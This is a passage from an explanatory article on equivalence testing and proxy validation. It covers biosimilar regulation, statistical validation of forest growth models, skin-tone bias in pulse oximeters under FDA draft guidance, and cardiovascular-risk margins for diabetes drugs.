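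European regulators have already adopted a similar policy. In March 2026, the European Medicines Agency finalised its *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development*, under which it no longer expects efficacy trials for biosimilars that laboratories can characterise thoroughly. The agency reasons that structure determines function, so two proteins with highly similar structures should have the same effect. It also points out that manufacturers have made major changes to their production processes since the 1990s without new efficacy trials, and that past trials of biosimilars generally added nothing decisive. Trials may still be necessary where the mechanism is poorly understood, or where a locally applied product barely enters the blood.

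The laboratory comparison that takes on this extra weight usually relies on a range calculated from the original drug rather than a TOST. The company measures at least 10 batches of the original, and often 15 to 30, and sets the range for each attribute at the mean plus or minus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. It then checks whether its own batches, usually six or more, fall inside. As with the scaled limits for variable drugs, the range is wider when the original varies more. Such a range does not in itself fix the probability of false certification. The FDA proposed formal equivalence tests for the most critical attributes in a 2017 draft, but withdrew it the following year.

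The American proposal has moved more slowly than its sponsors hoped. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, expected a final version within three to six months of October 2025, according to RAPS, but it was still a draft in March 2026. That month, the agency withdrew its 2015 guidance as out of date (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements*). In late August, *美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다* (안, 2026), covering a talk by the head of the FDA's biosimilars office, still described the move away from efficacy trials as a change in progress.

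The FDA also proposed in March to relax the requirements for blood-concentration studies. A company could compare its copy with a version of the original sold abroad, if it can justify the choice scientifically, and would no longer need a study against the American version. Makary estimated that this would save up to half the cost of these studies. The case for approval would then depend on comparing the copy with the foreign version by blood concentrations, and the foreign version with the American one by laboratory analysis. Error could accumulate across this chain of comparisons, a risk Axelsson describes.

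## Forest growth models: making the model prove that it predicts well

A forest growth model is a computer program that uses trees' present size, species and surroundings to predict how they will grow. Foresters use these models to decide how much timber to cut, because they cannot wait decades to see how much grows back. The model's prediction is the proxy, and the ground truth comes from permanent plots, where crews remeasure the trees after years or decades.

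Analysts validate a model by comparing its predictions with measurements. They commonly used difference tests, whose null hypothesis is that the model is acceptable. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, objected that a difference test with low power is more likely to validate a model. They reversed the null hypothesis, as TOST does, so that a model counts as unacceptable until there is evidence otherwise. They demonstrated the method on a forest growth model, using an extensive database of field measurements.

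Some later studies still used difference tests, sometimes alongside equivalence tests. *The Validation of the Mixedwood Growth Model (MGM)* (2013) evaluated a model of spruce and aspen forests in western Canada, using equivalence tests for the size of the trees but difference tests for their yearly growth. In one set of young mixed stands, the model overestimated the height growth of deciduous trees by 18.5%. With only 16 plots, the p-value was 0.077, so the researchers counted the prediction as unbiased. In another set, the model underestimated growth in trunk diameter by 10.7%. This error was smaller, but with 307 plots it was highly significant and counted as a bias. The 90% confidence interval for the error on the 16 plots runs from about 1% to 36%, so an equivalence test would have failed the model at any margin below 36%.

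### Testing the average error

The simplest equivalence test for a model uses its prediction errors. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the matching measurement and tests whether the average error, or bias, lies within a margin.

Robinson and Froese used a version by the statistician Stefan Wellek, which states the margin in standard deviations of the errors. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread from plot to plot. The analyst divides the average error by its standard error, as in an ordinary t-test, but validates the model only if the result is close enough to zero. The cut-off is the value that the statistic would fall below just 5% of the time if the true bias were exactly at the margin. In symbols, the model passes if

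|d| / (s/√n) < √F

where d is the average error, s the standard deviation of the errors, n the number of plots and ε the margin. F is the 5% point of a noncentral F distribution with 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality nε². Wellek called a margin of 0.25 standard deviations strict and 0.5 liberal, according to Robinson (2025), in *Package {equivalence}*, the manual for software that runs these tests.

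With 400 plots and the strict margin, the cut-off is about 3.3, so the model passes if its observed average error is below 0.17 standard deviations. The manual also restores a square root missing from the formula printed in the 2004 paper. Without it, the cut-off for 400 plots would be about 11, and a model could pass with an average error of up to 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the margin.

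### Right on average, wrong plot by plot

A model can match the average and still be a poor guide to individual plots. In this invented example, a model predicts how much wood eight plots will add in a decade, in cubic metres per hectare:

| Plot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 100 |
| Measured | 70 | 86 | 89 | 106 | 98 | 117 | 116 | 134 | 102 |
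| Error | −15 | −4 | −6 | +6 | −2 | +12 | +6 | +19 | +2 |

The errors have a standard deviation of 10.9, which gives a standard error of 3.8 for their average. The 90% interval for the bias runs from −5.3 to +9.3, so the model passes TOST even at a margin of 10% of the average prediction, or ±10 cubic metres. A forester who needs only the total for all eight plots can rely on the model. But it understates the differences between plots. It predicted that plot 8 would grow by 30 cubic metres more than plot 1, and the actual difference was 64.

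Much worse models can pass too. If a model predicted 102 for every plot, its average error would be zero, with a 90% interval of about ±14, so it would pass at a margin of 25%. A model that swapped high and low, predicting 134 for the plot that grew by 70 and 70 for the plot that grew by 134, would also have an average error of zero. Its interval would be about ±27, slightly too wide for a 25% margin, but a couple more plots of the same kind would narrow it enough to pass. With enough plots, both models would pass at any margin.

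Something similar can happen with real models. In 90 mature mixed stands, the Canadian model's predictions of conifer volume would have passed a test of the average at a margin of 21%. *The Validation of the Mixedwood Growth Model (MGM)* reports the model's efficiency, which compares its squared errors with those of a constant prediction equal to the measured average. An efficiency of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model is no better than the constant. For conifer volume in those stands, the efficiency was −0.31, so the model did worse than the constant.

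### Testing the slope as well

Robinson, Duursma and Marshall (2005), in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, added a second requirement, that measurements rise and fall in proportion to the predictions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the average prediction from every prediction.
2. Fit a straight line by regression: measured value = b₀ + b₁ × (prediction − average prediction). Because of the subtraction, the intercept b₀ is simply the average measured value. The slope b₁ is the rise in the measured value for each unit of rise in the prediction.
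3. Set a margin for each. A perfect model has an intercept equal to the average prediction and a slope of 1. With margins of 25%, the intercept must be within 25% of the average prediction, and the slope between 0.75 and 1.25.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each, and validate the model only if both intervals lie wholly inside their margins.

For the eight plots, the intercept is 102, with a 90% interval from 98.9 to 105.1. This interval lies within the margin of 75 to 125, so the model passes the intercept part of the test.

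To find the slope, the analyst subtracts 100 from each prediction, multiplies each difference by the corresponding measurement, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared differences. This gives 1,400 / 700 = 2.0. The measurements scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 4.58, so the slope's standard error is 4.58 / √700 = 0.17. The cut-off for 6 degrees of freedom is 1.943, so the 90% interval runs from 1.66 to 2.34. The model fails because the whole interval lies above 1.25.

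A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, too high for poor plots and too low for good ones, while a slope below 1 means they are too far apart. The software manual reverses these two descriptions. The model that swaps high and low has a slope of −1 and fails. The model that predicts 102 everywhere also fails, because no slope can be estimated when the predictions never vary.

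Leites, Robinson and Crookston (2009), in *Accuracy and equivalence testing of crown ratio models*, found that crown ratios predicted by the Forest Vegetation Simulator, a family of growth models used in the United States, varied too little. The crown ratio is the share of a tree's height that carries live branches. The simulator's North Idaho version overpredicted ratios below 40% and underpredicted those above 60%.

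Robinson's software tests the intercept and the slope at about 2.5% each instead of 5%, to allow for running two tests. If a model has to pass both, this correction is unnecessary, for the same reason that TOST needs none. The correction makes false certification rarer than the stated 5%, but good models then need more data to pass.

### Which models passed

Robinson and colleagues tried the regression test on three sets of data from northern Idaho. The first compared ten-year wood growth on 35 plots with the predictions of 4-PG, which simulates the processes of forest growth. The second compared two estimates of leaf area on 36 plots, one from the light that the canopy intercepts and one from tree measurements. The reference in this case was itself an estimate, because leaf area wasn't measured directly. The third used tree heights predicted from trunk diameters. The manual's examples with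 these data use margins of 25% for both intercept and slope in the growth and leaf-area cases, and 10% for the intercept and 20% for the slope in the tree-height case. Robinson and colleagues judged the new test superior to the traditional ones in all three cases.

Established models did poorly in larger trials. Froese and Robinson (2007), in *A validation and evaluation of the Prognosis individual-tree basal area increment model*, tested how well the inland Northwest version of the Forest Vegetation Simulator predicts the thickening of tree trunks. They used independent inventory data from the whole area where foresters usually apply it. The model failed their criteria for prediction but usually passed as a theory of growth, so its equations may have roughly the right form and still give inaccurate predictions. Froese and Robinson traced regional patterns in the bias to the way the model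 represents climate, and made that the priority for revision.

*Evaluating alternative implementations of the Lake States FVS diameter increment model* applied the regression test to the version for the Great Lakes region, using independent data from Michigan. The model failed for all of the 30 most common tree species. The Canadian model did better in its own validation, but much of the data used to test that model had also been used to build it, so the good agreement is weaker evidence that it predicts well.

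A good model can also fail for lack of data. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) studied tests of statistical assumptions in *Seeking evidence of absence* and found that equivalence and non-inferiority tests have low power to rule out many violations large enough to matter. In the Great Lakes case, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain all 30 failures, since the bias in ten-year growth averaged almost 17%.

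### Scatter around the line

Robinson and colleagues' test can show that measurements average about 120 when the model predicts about 120, but individual measurements may still be far from that average. The test therefore only partly checks what they describe it as checking, the similarity of individual predictions and observations.

Suppose a model's predictions average 100 cubic metres with a standard deviation of 20, the intercept and slope are exactly right, and the measurements scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 40. The prediction is then wrong by more than 40 cubic metres on about a third of plots. With 400 plots, the slope's standard error is 40 / (20 × √400) = 0.1, so a typical 90% interval runs from 0.84 to 1.16. The interval for the intercept is only about ±3 cubic metres. The model passes both the intercept and slope tests at 25%, although its efficiency is just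 0.2.

Scatter widens the confidence intervals, but more plots narrow them again, so a very imprecise model can pass if the sample is large enough. Scatter is also harder to correct than a wrong slope. The model in the eight-plot example fails the slope test, but a forester could correct most of its error by doubling each prediction's distance from the average. No such adjustment removes scatter. Detecting it takes a separate measure, such as efficiency or the limits of agreement, a range meant to contain most individual errors. *Improved interpretation of studies comparing methods of dietary assessment* (Batterham, 2016) combines the limits of agreement with equivalence testing.

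### Margins without a known cost

Setting the acceptable difference at a quarter of a standard deviation or a quarter of the mean ignores the consequences of an error. A 10% error in predicted growth might be harmless in a rough regional forecast but ruinous for a sawmill that has signed supply contracts. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, takes validation to mean that a model is acceptable for its intended use, which requires stating how well it must perform. Robinson (2019), in *Testing Simulation Models Using Frequentist Statistics*, also wants the acceptable difference to reflect the model's purposes.

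The case for standardised margins is that often nobody knows how much harm a given prediction error would do. One model may predict heights in metres, volumes in cubic metres and numbers of stems, for many users with different needs. A margin of 0.25 standard deviations is equally strict for all these predictions, in that an unbiased one needs about 140 plots for 80% power, whatever the units or the size of the errors. With a margin of 0.5, it needs about 35. Like the 80–125% rule, the convention also keeps analysts from picking their own margins.

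But the two kinds of standardised margin can give opposite verdicts. *The Validation of the Mixedwood Growth Model (MGM)* reports the smallest margin at which each prediction would pass, and two of its results show the conflict:

| Prediction | Smallest passing margin | As a share of the mean | In standard deviations of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the largest trees, 20 mixed plots in Saskatchewan | 2.41 m | 10% | 2.0 |
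| Deciduous stems per hectare, 51 young aspen plots in Alberta | 2,055 | 22% | 0.43 |

The height prediction does well relative to the mean but passes only with a margin four times Wellek's liberal one. The model consistently predicted heights about 1.75 m too low, and this bias is large in standard deviations because the errors varied little. The stem counts pass at Wellek's liberal margin because their errors vary widely.

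Setting the margin in standard deviations of the errors therefore favours erratic models. Suppose two models are both biased by 4 cubic metres, with error standard deviations of 10 and 40. The strict margin allows the first a bias of 2.5 cubic metres and the second a bias of 10. With about 300 plots, the erratic model will probably pass, even though the more precise one should fail. The scaled limits for highly variable drugs have a similar weakness, but they depend on the variability of the original drug, not on the errors of the product under test. Since 2008, Robinson's software has let users set the intercept's margin in real units in the regression test.

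Reporting the smallest margin at which the model passes lets users apply their own standards. The Canadian researchers chose this approach because the model may be a forester's only option, and they say users may accept larger deviations if no better model exists. That is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but it means a model with no competitor can hardly fail, which gives up much of what Robinson and Froese wanted from the reversed null hypothesis.

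One way to base a margin on consequences is to trace how an error affects the eventual decision. Leites and colleagues ran the growth simulator with measured crown ratios and again with predicted ones. Over 30 years, the two runs' growth predictions differed by 10% or less on more than half of the plots. A forester who can tolerate a 10% error in growth could use such a comparison to find the crown ratio error that would produce it, and use that as the margin.

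## Pulse oximeters: agreement on average, error in one group of patients

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors and patients often act when its reading crosses a fixed cut-off, so the effect of a small error on a decision is easier to trace than with a forest growth model.

The finger reading, SpO2, is a proxy for SaO2, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. A laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter measures SaO2 in a blood sample, and that measurement is the ground truth. Haemoglobin absorbs red and infrared light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The pulse oximeter compares how much the two kinds of light fluctuate with the pulse and converts the ratio into a percentage. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the same light.

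In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how often hospital oximeters had missed dangerously low oxygen. Among finger readings of 92% to 96%, which seem safe, blood samples showed a true saturation below 88% for 11.7% of readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In its 2023 discussion paper, *Approach for Improving the Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeter Devices*, the FDA cautions that the study was retrospective and that race may only be associated with the real cause. Abrams (2025), in *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin*, a comment to the FDA from the consumer group Public Citizen, cites a meta-analysis of 732,505 paired measurements that also found a disparity. Black patients were 67% more likely than white patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed.

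### What a pooled error figure hides

Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a company tests a new oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers. They breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff collect at least 200 pairs of finger readings and blood measurements. At least two volunteers, or 15% if that is more, should have dark skin, but the guidance does not specify how to assess skin colour. The international standard for oximeters also requires only ten people. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) point out in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* that the standard has no requirement about skin tone.

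The main result of such a test is a single number, the accuracy root mean square, or A_RMS. The analyst squares every error, averages the squares and takes the square root. For most sensors, the device passes if A_RMS is no more than about 3 percentage points. The number combines two kinds of error:

A_RMS² = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance is the squared standard deviation of the errors around that average.

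Suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high, on average, for 15% of the people tested and has no bias for the other 85%. The errors in both groups have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average squared error is 4 in the larger group and 9 + 4 = 13 in the smaller one. The pooled average is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13 = 5.35, so A_RMS is about 2.3 and the device passes. In the smaller group alone, A_RMS would be 3.6. The device could read 5.7 points too high, on average, for that group and the pooled A_RMS would still be below 3.

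### How wrong a single reading can be

Even when the average error is zero, a single patient's reading can be far off. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed reporting limits of agreement, which are the average error plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

An oximeter with widely scattered errors, like an imprecise forest model, can pass TOST on its average error if the sample is large enough. If it has no bias and a standard deviation of 4 points, its limits of agreement are −7.8 and +7.8 points, however many readings the analyst collects.

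*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the limits of agreement for three oximeters in a Brazilian hospital. The best of them, a Nihon Kohden bedside monitor, had an average error of 0.61 points and a standard deviation of 2.85, so its limits are 0.61 ± 1.96 × 2.85, or about −5.0 to +6.2. When this monitor reads 94%, the true saturation could be 89%, which is worryingly low, or 99%, which is normal. The monitor's A_RMS was 2.91, so it met the 2013 limit.

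The limits are estimates, and with 100 patients their 95% confidence intervals extend as far as −5.95 and +7.18. To show that about 95% of individual errors fall within a given margin, an analyst should check that these outer values fall within it too.

Limits of agreement can hide the error in one group, just as A_RMS does. In the invented example, the pooled limits are −4.0 and +4.9. About 17% of readings in the smaller group would be above the upper limit, compared with fewer than 1% in the larger group. To see the problem, the analyst would have to calculate limits for each group, or at least mark the groups on the plot.

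### The FDA's proposed test

*Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, January 2025), a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance, recommends testing at least 150 healthy adults and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings. Each person should contribute 17 to 30 pairs, with an average of 20 to 24. At least 30% of the pairs should fall in each third of the range from 70% to 100% saturation, because errors often differ between high and low oxygen levels.

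Staff would measure skin tone in two ways. They would match each person's forehead by eye to the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades, and at least a quarter of the participants should come from each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. They would also use an instrument to measure the skin where the sensor's light enters. The instrument records lightness, L*, and yellowness, b*, from which the analyst calculates the individual typology angle, or ITA:

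ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A higher individual typology angle (ITA) means lighter skin. In the darkest Monk group, at least half of the participants should have a forehead ITA of −50° or below.

The device would have to meet three criteria:

| Quantity | True saturation 70–85% | True saturation above 85% |
|---|---|---|
| A_RMS for all participants, over the whole range | below 3 points | below 3 points |
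| Largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |
| Difference in bias across 100° of ITA | below 3.5 points | below 1.5 points |

The second and third criteria are equivalence tests between subgroups. Their null hypothesis is that the oximeter's bias differs between people with lighter and darker skin by at least the margin. The FDA calls a device that passes both tests "non-disparate".

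### An estimate or a confidence bound

Under the draft, a company must show that it meets each of the three limits, using either a one-sided test at the 2.5% level or a 95% confidence interval. When saturation is above 85%, the whole interval for the difference in bias must lie between −1.5 and +1.5 points. This is TOST at the 2.5% level, the stricter of the two usual levels.

The FDA's 2023 discussion paper had proposed the same margins but applied them to the estimates. It gave an example with 24 participants, six of them in the lightest group and nine in the darkest. To see how much difference the change makes, suppose that within each group, people's average errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each person's readings scatter around that person's average by 2 points. Each person provides ten readings above 85% saturation.

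With six light-skinned and nine dark-skinned people, the standard error of the difference in bias is about 0.86 points. If the true difference were 2 points, the estimate would still fall below 1.5 about 28% of the time, and the faulty device would pass that comparison. Under the confidence rule, no device could pass with so few people, because the interval would extend about 1.9 points to either side of the estimate.

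With 50 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.33 and the interval extends about 0.65 points each way, so the device passes this comparison only if the observed difference is below about 0.85. A device whose true difference is 1.5 points passes 2.5% of the time. The pass rate is about 86% for a true difference of 0.5 points, but only about a third for a difference of 1 point, even though that is within the margin. The FDA has moved the burden of proof from patients to manufacturers, who can improve their chances of passing by making a more accurate device or recruiting more people.

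### Why readings from one person count for less

The 3,000 readings are not independent, because an oximeter that reads 2 points too high for one person will probably do so again a few minutes later. Skin tone also varies between people but hardly at all between one person's readings, so the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many people take part.

In the example, an analyst who treated the 500 readings in each group as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.33. The device would then pass with an observed difference of up to 1.19 points, and the probability of false certification would rise from 2.5% to about 17%. Even an unlimited number of readings from the same people would reduce the true standard error only from 0.33 to 0.30.

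The FDA's 2023 paper describes a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements. The model estimates how bias changes with ITA and saturation across all participants, while letting average error and the responses to ITA and saturation differ between participants. The 2025 draft does not prescribe a model for comparing bias, but for A_RMS and the limits of agreement it cites published methods for repeated readings.

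### What a device can pass and still get wrong

The two skin-tone criteria compare groups with each other, not with the blood measurement. An oximeter that reads 2 points too high on average in every group, with a standard deviation of 1.5, shows no difference between groups and has an A_RMS of 2.5. It could pass all three criteria and still miss low oxygen in patients of every skin tone.

A company could instead run TOST on each group's bias relative to the blood measurement and certify the device only if every group passes. As with the two tests in TOST, the significance threshold could stay the same, but the company would need more participants. If each of three separate groups had a 90% chance of passing, all three would pass only about 73% of the time.

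The test also needs conditions under which a bad device would perform badly. Michael Lipnick, of a San Francisco laboratory that studies low blood oxygen, and colleagues raised this concern in a *JAMA* commentary, reprinted by Medical Brief as *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. Manufacturers commonly warm volunteers' hands to improve blood flow and strengthen the signal, and some data suggest that this can mask differences in accuracy between skin tones. A hospital patient with cold hands and low blood pressure gives a much weaker signal. The FDA draft would require companies to report the strength of volunteers' pulse signals but would still allow them to warm hands. The study could therefore lack assay sensitivity however many people took part.

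### The NHS England study

Martin and colleagues tested five models of fingertip oximeter that NHS England had supplied to covid patients for home use. Between June 2022 and August 2024, they studied 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. These patients were already having regular arterial blood samples taken as part of their treatment. Just before a routine sample, staff put two of the study oximeters on fingers of the same hand. This produced 11,018 pairs of finger and blood measurements. An instrument measured skin tone on the back of the hand, and the researchers deliberately recruited many patients with darker skin.

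All five models gave higher readings for patients with darker skin at the same true saturation. Readings for a typical patient in the darkest category (ITA of −44°) averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher than those for a typical patient with light skin (46°), depending on the model.

The oximeters tended to read too low when true saturation was high and too high when it was low. The upward shift in readings for darker skin therefore brought them closer to the truth at high saturations and further from it at low ones. A_RMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, because it depended mostly on random scatter. Martin and colleagues conclude that it is too insensitive to reveal differences of this size.

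The effect on decisions was much larger. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. The researchers calculated how often an oximeter showed more than 94% when the true saturation was 92% or less, so that a patient at home would have had no warning. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Each model missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin as in patients with light skin. Patients with dark skin also had fewer false alarms, because the same upward shift in readings lowers both sensitivity and the false positive rate.

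A simple calculation shows how such a small shift can have this effect. Take a patient whose true saturation is 91%, and an oximeter whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The oximeter misses the problem if it reads more than 3 points too high:

| Average error | Readings above 94% | A_RMS |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | 11% | 2.1 |
| +1.0 points | 16% | 2.2 |
| +1.5 points | 23% | 2.5 |
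| +2.0 points | 31% | 2.8 |

If the average error is 0.5 points for light skin and 2.0 for dark skin, the oximeter misses low oxygen nearly three times as often in patients with dark skin. Yet A_RMS, the old figure, is below 3 in both groups, so calculating it separately for each group would not have revealed the problem.

Similar errors may affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Sleep studies often rely on an oximeter to judge how severe it is. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study that compared scoring by oxygen level with airflow measurements. In Black participants, scoring by oxygen level identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in the airflow measurements than it did in white participants.

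The NHS study is a limited guide to home use. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, and earlier research found that this worsens the effect of skin tone, so the differences may be smaller in people well enough to stay at home. Only 16% of the blood measurements were at or below 92%, and estimates for very low oxygen were imprecise. The study did not cover the more expensive oximeters that hospitals normally use.

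### A study that could not settle the question

Barros and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 100 patients in a single intensive care unit. They tested two portable fingertip models and the hospital's Nihon Kohden monitor, and measured skin tone on both the back of the hand and the pad of the finger. For each device, they estimated how much the bias changed between light and dark skin, over 100° of ITA on the hand and 60° on the finger. The last column below gives the smallest margin at which each result would have passed an equivalence test, using the 95% interval:

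| Device | Skin measured | Difference in bias, in points (95% interval) | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Tech | hand | −2.05 (−4.99 to 0.87) | 4.99 |
| G-Tech | finger | 1.15 (−0.66 to 2.83) | 2.83 |
| Multilaser | hand | −2.04 (−4.78 to 0.83) | 4.78 |
| Multilaser | finger | 0.82 (−1.40 to 3.10) | 3.10 |
| Nihon Kohden | hand | 0.35 (−1.86 to 2.81) | 2.81 |
| Nihon Kohden | finger | 1.29 (−0.32 to 2.72) | 2.72 |

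Every interval includes zero, so no device shows a statistically significant skin-tone bias. But every interval also extends past 1.5 points, so the data don't rule out a bias large enough to matter, and none of the devices would pass the FDA's proposed test.

Barros and colleagues report no evidence of skin-tone bias but accept that a small effect remains possible. The intervals are also compatible with a large effect, of almost 5 points for two of the devices. The study was not designed to look for skin-tone bias. The researchers chose the sample size to compare average readings, and only ten patients were in the darkest category, compared with 150 in the NHS study.

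The researchers also conclude that age and true saturation matter more than skin tone. The effect of age is more certain than that of skin tone, but not clearly larger. Readings rose relative to the true value by 0.05 to 0.06 points per year of age, or 2.0 to 2.4 points over 40 years. The 40-year change is about as large as the estimated skin-tone difference for two of the devices when the researchers measured skin tone on the hand.

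Barros and colleagues are right that an estimate without a confidence interval can mislead. They suggest this partly explains why they found no bias, because they think the FDA relies mainly on estimates. That is true of the 2023 proposal, but under the 2025 draft these wide intervals would count against the devices. Their strongest finding is that two of the three oximeters had large random error (A_RMS above 3), which makes a difference between groups harder to detect.

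### Is 1.5 points the right margin?

Martin and colleagues argue that the FDA may need a stricter margin. They write that a device whose bias varied by 1.5 points across 100° of ITA would count as non-disparate, even though differences of up to that size in their own study came with large differences in how often oximeters missed low oxygen.

This criticism slightly overstates how lenient the draft is, because the upper confidence bound must be below 1.5, not just the estimate. In the invented example with 50 people per group, the observed difference had to be below 0.85 to pass. The worst of the NHS models would almost certainly fail, but the criticism holds for the better ones. Even the model with the smallest difference, 0.6 points, missed low oxygen more than twice as often in patients with dark skin, and a model like that could pass.

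In the 2023 paper, the FDA gave the "current limits of the pulse oximeter technology" as its reason for the margins. The margins therefore reflect what manufacturers can achieve more than how many extra missed cases patients should accept. According to the commentary in Medical Brief, the cut-offs also rest largely on assumptions and on preliminary data from only one or two oximeters.

There are good reasons not to demand much more. A range of 100° runs nearly from the lightest to the darkest human skin, so the difference between most pairs of patients would be smaller. A tighter margin would also require much larger studies. With the variation assumed earlier and a true difference of 0.25 points, a company would need about 30 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1.5 points, but about 170 with a margin of 0.75. If no device could pass, hospitals would have to keep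 using their current devices, which companies tested under the weaker standard.

Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement, but they think that even 150 participants may be too many. They expect that only one or two manufacturers could run such studies soon, and warn of higher prices and reduced access. They would let companies justify smaller samples for more consistent devices, using a design that adjusts the number of participants as data come in. The draft mentions this option but gives no minimum number of participants. They also object that the draft defines dark skin objectively for only half of the darkest group, so as few as 12.5% of all participants might have skin that an instrument would classify as dark.

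Abrams considers the proposed standards reasonable and is less worried about cost. The San Francisco laboratory tested 33 oximeters and found that 13 failed the 2013 accuracy standard and that price was not strongly related to accuracy. Accurate oximeters can therefore be cheap, but they might not stay cheap if each new model needed a much larger trial. Abrams objects more to the proposed label, which would describe the device as performing "comparably" across skin tones. He wants it to give the measured difference between very light and very dark skin and the number of people tested. Doctors could then judge a difference of 1.2 points for themselves, although Abrams and Lipnick both doubt that many would read the label.

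A margin based on missed cases would answer Martin and colleagues more directly. For the example patient at 91%, if regulators would accept a rise in missed readings from 11% to at most 16%, the margin would have to be half a point. Regulators could also limit the difference in missed readings directly. The laboratory study deliberately lowers volunteers' oxygen, so it would supply many of the low readings that such a test needs, though it might not reproduce the poor circulation of real patients.

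The FDA could still change the margin, because the guidance remains a draft. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA listed pulse oximeters only among documents "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the guidance a second-tier priority for the following year, meaning it will publish a final version if resources permit. Until then, the 2013 recommendations remain in place, with their ten volunteers and pooled error figure. Even the final version would be a recommendation, so companies could propose another way to show that their devices work.

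## Diabetes drugs: ruling out heart risk behind a good blood-sugar reading

Hospital staff can check an oximeter against a blood sample within minutes. The outcomes that matter most for a diabetes drug take years to appear, and blood sugar, the usual proxy, may not reflect them even when a laboratory measures it accurately.

That proxy is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. High blood sugar damages small blood vessels in the eyes, kidneys and nerves, and lowering HbA1c reduces this damage. The effect on the large vessels that supply the heart and brain is much less predictable, as Nissen and Wolski pointed out in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007). Yet cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes. Until December 2008,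 manufacturers only had to show that their drugs lowered blood sugar, according to American Medical News (2009).

### The evidence against relying on blood sugar

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, reached the American market in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In five of the trials submitted for its approval, 1,967 patients took rosiglitazone and 793 took something else, too few to reveal its effect on heart attacks. Eight years later, Nissen and Wolski pooled the results of 42 trials:

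| | Rosiglitazone | Control | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,560 | 12,283 | |
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |

For rare events, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two risks, so the estimate is 43% more heart attacks with rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski compared the groups within each trial before combining the results, because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. One large trial had twice as many controls as rosiglitazone patients. The totals in the table ignore these differences, which is why they show a lower heart attack rate with rosiglitazone (0.55%) than in the controls (0.59%).

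The evidence was fragile because most of the trials were small and short, none was designed to study heart disease, and few had independent experts check the diagnoses. Nissen and Wolski warned that reclassifying a few events could change the result.

A trial called ACCORD tested the proxy more directly, in 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, compared intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, with standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%. After a year, the median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was 1.22 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.46). The investigators ended the intensive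 treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years. It had improved the proxy without lowering the risk of death. The trial did not establish why more patients died in the intensive group, but the cause may have been their drugs or the episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that were more common in that group.

### A margin for heart risk

The FDA responded in December 2008 with new guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). It kept HbA1c as the measure of whether a drug works, because lower blood sugar relieves symptoms and should protect the small vessels. But it added a separate test of heart risk. The company counts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug and in a control group, and calculates the ratio of the two risks with a 95% confidence interval. What happens next depends on the upper end of that interval:

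| Upper bound of the risk ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more data before it applies for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but generally requires a further trial to bring the bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The FDA can approve the drug, generally without a further heart trial |

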